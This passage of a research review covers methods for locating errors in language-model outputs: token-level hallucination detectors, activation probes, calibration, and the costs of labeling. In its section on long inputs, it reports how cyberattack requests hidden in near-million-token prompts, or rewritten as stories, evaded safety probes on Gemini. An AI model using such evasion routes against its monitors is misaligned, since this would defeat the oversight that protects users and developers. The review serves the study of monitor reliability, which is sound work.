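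On short answers from the largest model, reading only the last token worked better than HaMI. Reading every token helped much more with long answers than with short ones. But for the two larger models, the training data for long answers included only 69 and 35 faulty responses. GPT-5 mini also labeled the long answers without reference answers to check them against.

Fujikawa and Sato also explain what P contributes. In their experiments, multiplying the internal states by 1 + P lowered error scores, and it lowered them more for sound answers. One reason is that language models give more consistent answers when they are right. The detector also learns to react more strongly to the scaling in sound answers. The average margin, meaning how far scores lie on the correct side of the boundary, therefore grows if

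(number of sound answers) × (their average drop) > (number of faulty answers) × (their average drop).

If scores drop by 3 for sound answers and by 1 for faulty ones, the margin grows as long as there is more than one sound answer for every three faulty ones. But a larger margin doesn't guarantee a better ranking, since multiplying all scores by ten would increase the margin without changing the ranking. In practice, P raised the average AUC-ROC by 0.01 to 0.05 on short answers and made almost no difference on long ones. Long answers to the same prompt probably seldom agree in every detail. If all five sampled answers differ in meaning, each gets P = 1/5, so P can't tell them apart. Using P is also slow. HaMI with P checked fewer than 0.3 short answers per second, while the new detector checked at least 2,500.

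Taking the maximum first leaves no token with its own score. Averaging first doesn't cause this problem if the final formula is linear, as in the review model of Pappas and Popescu-Belis. Maxima can also hide a second error, much as minimum pooling can. If one feature responds to wrong place names and has the value 0.9 at "Prague" and 0.8 at "Baltic", the detector keeps only the 0.9. A developer could trace each maximum back to its token to see which tokens determined the verdict, but this wouldn't show which ones are false. Fujikawa and Sato leave localisation to future work.

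### Detectors trained on marked errors

Two other detectors from 2026 learn from labels on tokens, and their developers tested localisation directly. For *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four language models label the faulty fragments in mathematical solutions. They combined these labels, giving more weight to the more reliable models, and trained small detectors called TokenHD on the combined labels.

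On incorrect solutions from the Math-500 test, the largest version had a token-level F₁ of 64.6%. On correct solutions, it accepted 98.7% of the tokens, which amounts to about six or seven false flags in a 500-token solution. GPT-5 and o3 produced the reference labels, but people who checked a sample rated the mathematics labels 4.63 out of 5 on average.

Initially, all the training solutions came from GPT-4o-mini. The next table shows F₁ on faulty solutions to other tasks and from another model, before and after Min and colleagues added code and solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash to the training data.

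| Test | Author of the solutions | Original training | With added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | GPT-4o-mini | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Math-500 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| CodeElo (programming) | GPT-4o-mini | 49.4% | 73.6% |
| CodeElo (programming) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.4% | 68.2% |

Adding code solved most of the problem with code, but adding Gemini's mathematics hardly helped with that material, so its errors may be harder to find or label.

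CORTEX, from Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, checks answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents. A second language model reads the answer twice, once with the documents and once without. At each token, CORTEX uses the difference between the two internal states:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents).

CORTEX is based on the idea that the documents should affect a supported claim more than an invented one. A later token may rely on a fact the answer has already taken from the documents, so CORTEX also calculates how much of the difference comes from earlier tokens. A classifier trained on token labels turns these features into error scores.

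Furumai and colleagues report separate results for whole answers and for tokens, and the best method differs between the two. On the HalluRAG dataset, with internal states from Llama, an existing method called RAGLens was better at detecting faulty answers (AUC-ROC 0.891 against 0.848), while CORTEX was better at locating the errors (0.836 against 0.743). HalluRAG's labels mark whole sentences, so the second comparison measures how well the methods find faulty sentences. That comparison may be slightly unfair to RAGLens, which Furumai and colleagues had to adapt to score tokens.

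### Where an error begins

The first token of an error is easier to detect than the later ones. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how uncertain four language models were at each token of their answers. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked unsupported passages. Uncertainty distinguished the first token of a marked passage from unmarked tokens with an AUC-ROC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens it was only slightly above 0.5. Once a model has written the start of a wrong name, its uncertainty about the rest of the name may be low.

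A detector based on uncertainty may therefore mark only the start of an error, which is still useful to a reader. Counting every missed token would underestimate such a detector. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) avoids this by giving each marked name or other entity the highest error score among its tokens.

CORTEX instead smooths its scores by assuming that neighbouring tokens have the same label with probability 0.993. The smoothed scores agree better with the passages people mark, which usually cover several words, but smoothing can erase a short error. If three tokens have error scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, smoothing reduces the middle score to 0.11. For detecting faulty answers, Furumai and colleagues use a probability of 0.93, which reduces the middle score only to 0.24. The best amount of smoothing depends on whether the goal is to detect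 faulty answers or to locate the errors in them.

### Probes trained on whole conversations

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states as input. It needs very little extra computation because the model computes these states anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, each with one label. They tested the probes on other datasets, including medical notes and attempts to elicit harmful replies.

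McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling the tokens. Attention, a softmax-weighted average and a plain average worked best. The maximum and the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens did well on only one dataset, and the last token consistently did poorly. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. If so, there may be no single passage for an overseer to find.

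Their pictures of token scores show how a probe can score a word as dangerous but give it little weight. In one request, "jammer" had the highest danger score, but most of the attention went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as harmless. The probe also flagged a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when "emergency" was removed.

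Other pooling functions work better for other tasks. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes probes for detecting vulnerable code, where a few lines can decide the label. Cross-validation selected the maximum, over either single tokens or short windows. The probes classified 72% to 77% of the test samples correctly, while the probed models did no better than guessing when asked directly. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention did worse than a plain average, perhaps because there were too few positive examples for it to learn which tokens matter.

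*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that taking the plain average of token scores lets developers colour each token by its score. But the colours don't show whether each token's score is correct.

### When the input gets longer

Pooling can fail badly on texts unlike the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts filled with computer code, many close to a million tokens long.

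| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely affects the average score. With the maximum score, a single misleading token is enough to cause a false alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, a harmless prompt of this length would have a 59% chance of setting off the probe.

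The version with windows avoids both problems, and training it takes far less compute than training on long prompts. It could also show a reviewer which ten tokens caused the alarm, although Kramár and colleagues measured only detection. This version still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

### What to check before relying on a score

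An overseer who wants to use sentence scores to locate errors needs to test how well they rank sentences within a faulty response. If one of ten sentences is false, choosing a sentence at random finds it 10% of the time. A useful scorer should give the false sentence the lowest score much more often than that.

The test labels also need checking. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short descriptions based on longer texts. Experts examined a sample and found no error in slightly more than half of the marked passages. The workers had probably marked information they couldn't quickly find in the source.

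Sentence scores should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of sentences with a soundness score of 0.8 are sound. Training on response labels doesn't guarantee this, even if the response scores are perfectly calibrated, because different sets of sentence scores can give the same response score.

Calibration also depends on how common faults are. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so about 98% of alarms were correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the same probe would raise about 1,040 alarms per 100,000 conversations, and only 43 would be correct. This may be acceptable if a stronger model checks the alarms, as McKenzie and colleagues propose, but it is hardly acceptable if a person has to check each one.

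A scorer can raise few false alarms and still miss many errors. The simplest way to estimate how many it misses is to have people read a random sample of the passages it accepted, drawn from the texts it currently has to judge. If 300 such passages contain no errors, the true share of faulty passages among those it accepts is probably below 1%. The overseer has to repeat the check when the topics, response length or language model change.

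A probe may also add no information beyond the visible text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares monitors that use internal states with monitors that read only the text, and with combinations of the two. The "emergency exit" example shows why this comparison is needed, since a simple word list would have produced the same error.

### Do highlights help people find errors?

Marking the likely error can help another language model correct it. In *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (2024), a model corrected clinical notes better when the prompt included the predicted location of the error, but not when the model also had to reason at length.

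The results for people are mixed. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), participants compared cars using a language model that gave some wrong answers. Colouring the answers by the model's confidence significantly improved people's accuracy. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link facts in a question to the parts of an answer that use them. People checked the highlighted answers faster but were also more likely to accept them, including wrong ones.

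The difference may come from what the colours mean. Marking low confidence shows people where to be careful, while marking supporting facts can make an answer look well founded. Neither study used scores learned from ratings of whole responses, and such scores could mislead people in another way. If a scorer highlights the true sentence about the Black Sea but not the false one about Prague, a reader may check the first, find it correct and trust the rest. A fair experiment would include answers whose highlights miss the error, and compare readers' accuracy with that of people who see no highlights.

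## When is it better to label sentences directly?

The methods described so far infer sentence scores from ratings because researchers expect sentence labels to cost much more. The few available measurements suggest that the difference is often small, and language models can now label sentences for a few cents each. A developer who has to collect new data should therefore compare the options before choosing ratings.

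### What a sentence label costs

Wu and colleagues paid the same crowd workers for both kinds of label in QA-Feedback, so the two can be compared directly. Each question took about 6 minutes and paid about $1.65, whether workers marked the errors in one answer and wrote a corrected version or compared four answers in all six possible pairs.

For the roughly 2,850 training questions, each task thus took about 285 hours and cost $4,700. The comparisons yielded 14,981 preferences, not counting ties. The marked errors yielded 15,438 relevance labels for parts of sentences and 5,011 factuality labels for whole sentences, plus a judgment of each answer's completeness. For the same money, workers therefore supplied more labels by marking errors than by comparing answers. They also agreed with each other more often about errors than about preferences. Two workers gave the same factuality label to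 92% of sentences, although they seldom marked exactly the same words. The result might have been different with a quicker rating, such as a thumb up or down, which takes much less time than comparing four answers.

For most of the PRM800K dataset, OpenAI had labelers judge the steps of a solution in order and stop at the first wrong one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) say in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that this takes about as much work as judging the whole solution when there is no known answer to compare it with. In that case, a labeler can reject a solution only by finding a mistake, and so already knows which step is wrong.

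People who judged whole solutions would have to read about as much as people who labeled the steps, which weakens the claim that FRACTAL needs only about 10% of the labels. In mathematics, the real saving comes from using programs instead of people to check final answers.

The argument also applies to factual answers under the minimum rule. A rater who marks a ten-sentence answer sound should have checked all ten sentences, so labeling each one adds only the time it takes to click. If reading and checking the answer takes 180 seconds and each click adds five, the ten labels take 230 seconds, 28% more than the single rating. Raters can work faster by rating from a general impression, but then their ratings are less likely to follow the minimum rule.

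Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, had annotators mark the errors in translated paragraphs as minor or major, then give an overall score. This took a median of 29 seconds per paragraph, compared with 38 for full MQM annotation, which also classifies each error. They estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much as an overall score alone, but they had no times for overall scores, and part of the difference is the higher pay of MQM experts. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that annotation time correlated more strongly with the length of a translation (0.30 at most) than with the number of marked errors (0.12 at most). This suggests that annotators spend much of the time reading, which an overall score also requires.

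Direct labels can be unreliable, however. When Kocmi and colleagues had annotators repeat their work two months later, the same person marked an overlapping error in only about 30% of cases. The MQM experts in their study marked 0.53 errors per paragraph, while another team had marked 3.37 in the same translations. Labeling each sentence as a whole avoids disagreements about where an error starts and ends, but not about what counts as an error. Lightman and colleagues therefore tested their labelers on 30 solutions and kept only those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time.

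### A fifth of the sentence labels

Makhija and colleagues also trained their scorer on a random 20% of the sentence labels, with and without FRACTAL. This is roughly as many labels as there are responses, except on MultiSpanQA, where it is almost twice as many. The last three columns give the AUC-ROC on sentences.

| Dataset | Response labels | Sentence labels (20%) | FRACTAL, response labels only | Sentence labels only | Both |
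|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA | 5,000 | 9,400 | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.691 |
| QA-Feedback | 14,000 | 18,760 | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.585 |
| WikiCatSum | 45,000 | 41,800 | 0.643 | 0.773 | 0.662 |
| PRM800K | 98,000 | 132,600 | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.599 |

Labeling sentences directly works much better than FRACTAL on WikiCatSum, even with slightly fewer labels. It recovers 82% of the fully supervised model's improvement over guessing, compared with 43% for FRACTAL, though some of this lead may come from formatting that reveals the artificial errors. Direct labeling is also clearly better on QA-Feedback, where the response labels are human preferences. FRACTAL leads by 0.029 on MultiSpanQA with about half as many labels, but that difference is only 1.4 standard errors.

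The tie on PRM800K may understate how well FRACTAL works. OpenAI chose solutions that looked convincing but had wrong final answers, so only about 14% of the solutions reach the correct answer. Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing such solutions makes step labels 2.6 times as data-efficient. But a label of 0 on a whole solution carries little information, and most of these solutions would get one. Lightman and colleagues considered this selection unsuitable for training a model on solution labels alone.

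Adding the sentence labels to FRACTAL improved it on all four datasets, though by 0.006 or less on MultiSpanQA and PRM800K. Combining the two kinds of label also beat using sentence labels alone on three datasets, but the difference is clear only on MultiSpanQA. On the fourth, WikiCatSum, the combination lowered the AUC-ROC from 0.773 to 0.662, a drop of about eight standard errors, though accuracy rose slightly, from 0.652 to 0.674. Makhija and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they note that the combination did better on most measures.

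Pseudo-labels may have caused the loss. If the final model trained on the 41,800 true labels and on pseudo-labels for the other 167,200 sentences, four-fifths of its training labels came from a weaker model. Giving the true labels more weight might have prevented the loss.

The same number of labels can also take more or less work, depending on how the sentences are chosen. A random fifth of the sentences in WikiCatSum would come from about 29,000 of the 45,000 summaries, and a labeler would have to read the source documents for each of those summaries. Labeling every sentence in 9,000 summaries would produce about as many labels with less than a third of the reading. These labels might be slightly less useful, because they would cover fewer topics.

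Lightman and colleagues compared step labels with whole-solution labels on the same solutions. Human labels were too expensive for this experiment, so they used a large reward model to label either every step up to the first error or the solution as a whole, then trained smaller models on these labels. The models trained on step labels were better at picking a correct solution out of 500, whether they were trained on one solution per problem or 200. If both kinds of label take a person the same time per solution, step labels are the better choice even for ranking whole solutions.

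### Labels from other models

An entailment model can label sentences without new human labels if it has a source to compare them with. But the entailment model that Makhija and colleagues used did worse on both WikiCatSum and MultiSpanQA than their scorer did with a fifth of the sentence labels. Entailment models may also misjudge sentences that depend on their context.

Fact-checking pipelines first split a response into separate claims. They would turn "It flows through Prague" into "The Danube flows through Prague", search for evidence, and have a model judge whether the evidence supports the claim. A sentence counts as sound if the evidence supports all its claims. The pipeline can make errors at each stage, such as assigning "it" to the wrong river, missing the relevant source or misreading that source.

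A language model can also judge the sentences directly. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) reports that labeling opinions with three models and an adjudicator costs $0.017 to $0.036 per sentence, compared with about $0.55 for one crowd worker. At these prices, labeling all 209,000 training sentences in WikiCatSum would cost between $3,600 and $7,500, while human labels for a fifth of them would cost $23,000. The true costs would be higher, because checking a summary requires reading its sources.

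The quality of these labels varies. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had people and language models mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Crowd workers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, compared with $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers checked samples of the marks without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, and 45.3% of the marks by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. Half of the models' marks came from a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles, so the comparison may understate how well the models did. Some of the models' mistakes were systematic, such as treating rounded numbers as misleading.

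*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with professional annotators. The table shows F₁ scores for agreement between the errors marked by the models and by the annotators in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations.

| What had to match | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
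| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Text without any errors | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

The four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) came close to human agreement on major errors but not on minor ones. They were also bad at counting characters. At least 80% of the positions they gave for an error didn't match the words they quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues had to search for the quoted words instead. Numbering the sentences and asking the model to judge each one would avoid this. All four models are weaker than the best current ones.

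Judges do much better in mathematics, where the best scored about twice as high as LCA on ProcessBench. Cheaper judges can be far less accurate. Min and colleagues found GPT-5 and o3 too expensive for labeling their whole training set, so they used four cheaper models. On faulty Math-500 solutions, these models' token-level F₁ ranged from 44% to 71%, measured against labels from GPT-5 and o3.

Min and colleagues then removed some of the bad labels by discarding solutions whose final answer was wrong but in which the four judges found no error. Human ratings could serve the same purpose for other kinds of text. If a judge accepts every sentence of a response that people rated faulty, the response deserves a closer look, because the judge may have missed an error or the raters may have objected to something that isn't in any one sentence.

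### Choosing a method

Ratings of whole texts are the obvious choice when many already exist, as with the customer reviews used to train MILNET, which got good results. They also work better when the aggregation rule is known to hold, either because raters answered a narrow enough question or because of how the data was produced.

Sometimes nobody can label the sentences. A customer whose machine still doesn't work after following ten repair instructions may have no idea which instruction was wrong. The laboratory tests of drug molecules that led to multiple-instance learning had the same limitation. A language model might identify the faulty instruction if the machine is common, but probably not if it is a prototype described only in a company's internal documents. Learning from outcomes may then be the only option, provided that many sets of instructions share some steps.

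The case is less clear for private preferences. A judge can't know that a particular reader dislikes anecdotes unless the reader has revealed it, for example through ratings. But one reader provides few ratings, and FRACTAL's weakest result came from preferences. Asking the reader to cross out a few unwanted sentences would probably teach a model more than ten more thumbs-down ratings.

If a developer is paying for new human judgments, sentence labels are usually a better choice than ratings of whole responses. The case for them is strongest when responses are long and contain few errors, because a rating of 0 then leaves the most possibilities for which sentences are wrong, and the rater has to read the whole response either way. If a language model has the necessary sources and has proved reliable on similar text, it should do most of the labeling, and people should check a sample.

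### Why every method needs some labeled sentences

Whichever method a developer chooses, only labels on sentences can show whether its sentence scores are right. Accurate predictions of the ratings don't prove it, and neither does agreement between several judges, which may all make the same mistake. If a person labels the sentences, a second person needs to label them too, since a scorer can hardly be expected to match one person's labels better than another person does. Developers also need the test labels to choose settings, such as the temperature in LCA.

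*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that such a check can be small. The researchers inspected all 450 step labels in their 150-example test set and corrected 46, about 10%. They may have missed some mistakes, because people who see an existing label tend to accept it.

A high overall agreement rate can hide poor agreement on one kind of sentence. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labeled the steps of a system that answers questions by searching. Researchers who checked 50 runs gave the same labels 84% of the time. A separate comparison with a stronger model used kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. A test set therefore needs enough examples of each kind of sentence that matters.

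Developers can usually afford to label enough sentences to test a scorer. If a scorer finds the false sentence in 70% of 200 faulty responses, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. At Wu and colleagues' rates, marking the errors in 200 answers would take 20 hours and cost $330, or twice that with two independent workers per answer. Existing ratings can help find the faulty responses. If developers use these labels to choose a pooling function or a judge, they need a second labeled set to measure the final accuracy, because the winning method's score on the first set will be partly due to luck.
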